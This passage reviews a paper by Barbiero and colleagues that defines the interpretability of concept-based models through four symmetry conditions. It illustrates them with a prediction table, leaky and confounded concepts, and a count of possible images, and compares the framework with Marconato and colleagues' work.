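Barbiero and colleagues take a broader approach in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. A symmetry here is a change of description that preserves something important. They propose four conditions for calling a model interpretable to a particular user:

- **Inference equivariance.** The user can predict the model's answers in her own terms, as in their 2025 definition of interpretability.
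- **Information invariance.** The model reduces the input to what the task needs without losing anything relevant to the answer.
- **Concept-closure invariance.** A translated name applies to the same objects. Translating "black" as "noir" passes, but translating it as "un" doesn't.
- **Structural invariance.** The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as weighted sums.

Name transfer tests whether a person can predict a variable from a concept. The first condition tests whether she can predict the model's answer, which also depends on the last step. One of their examples has two users and a model that tends to say yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. With numbers filled in, its probabilities might be:

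| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 12% |
| yes | no | 88% |
| no | yes | 88% |
| yes | yes | 12% |

A student who thinks only in weighted sums sees that each concept alone makes "yes" more likely and expects both together to make it more likely still. A researcher who also corrects for the case where both are present predicts all four rows correctly. Even if both variables are perfectly aligned with both people's concepts, the model is interpretable only to the researcher. Marconato and colleagues also want people to be able to follow the last step, but they state this separately from alignment.

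Testing a user's predictions can also expose leaks. If she is told only that a cat and a dog both have tails, she will predict the same answer for both. A model that uses the leaky "tail" variable may give a different answer for each, and the mismatch shows that the variable contains something the word "tail" doesn't convey.

But predicting the model's answers isn't enough, as Barbiero and colleagues stress. The digit network that reads 4 + 6 as 5 + 5 gives the total anyone would predict, although it misreads both digits. The condition on concepts is meant to rule out such cases by requiring the model's "4" to apply to the same pictures as the person's. This check can't distinguish two concepts that always appear together in the pictures. If every photograph with a cow also has mountains, and vice versa, both words apply to the same photographs, and someone still has to remove the cow to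 find out which word fits.

The second condition shortens the test of predictions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, or about 1.3 · 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to check. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything the task needs, the user has to predict only 1,024 cases. (Barbiero and colleagues wrongly put the number of images above the number of atoms in the observable universe; common estimates are near 10⁸⁰.)

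Some researchers doubt that interpretability can have a universal definition, because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four conditions refer explicitly to a user. However, they take as given which kinds of model the user can reason about, and they report no experiment with people. Marconato and colleagues have the same problem with the word "simulatable". To fill this gap in either framework, someone would have to give users several kinds of model and record which ones they can predict.
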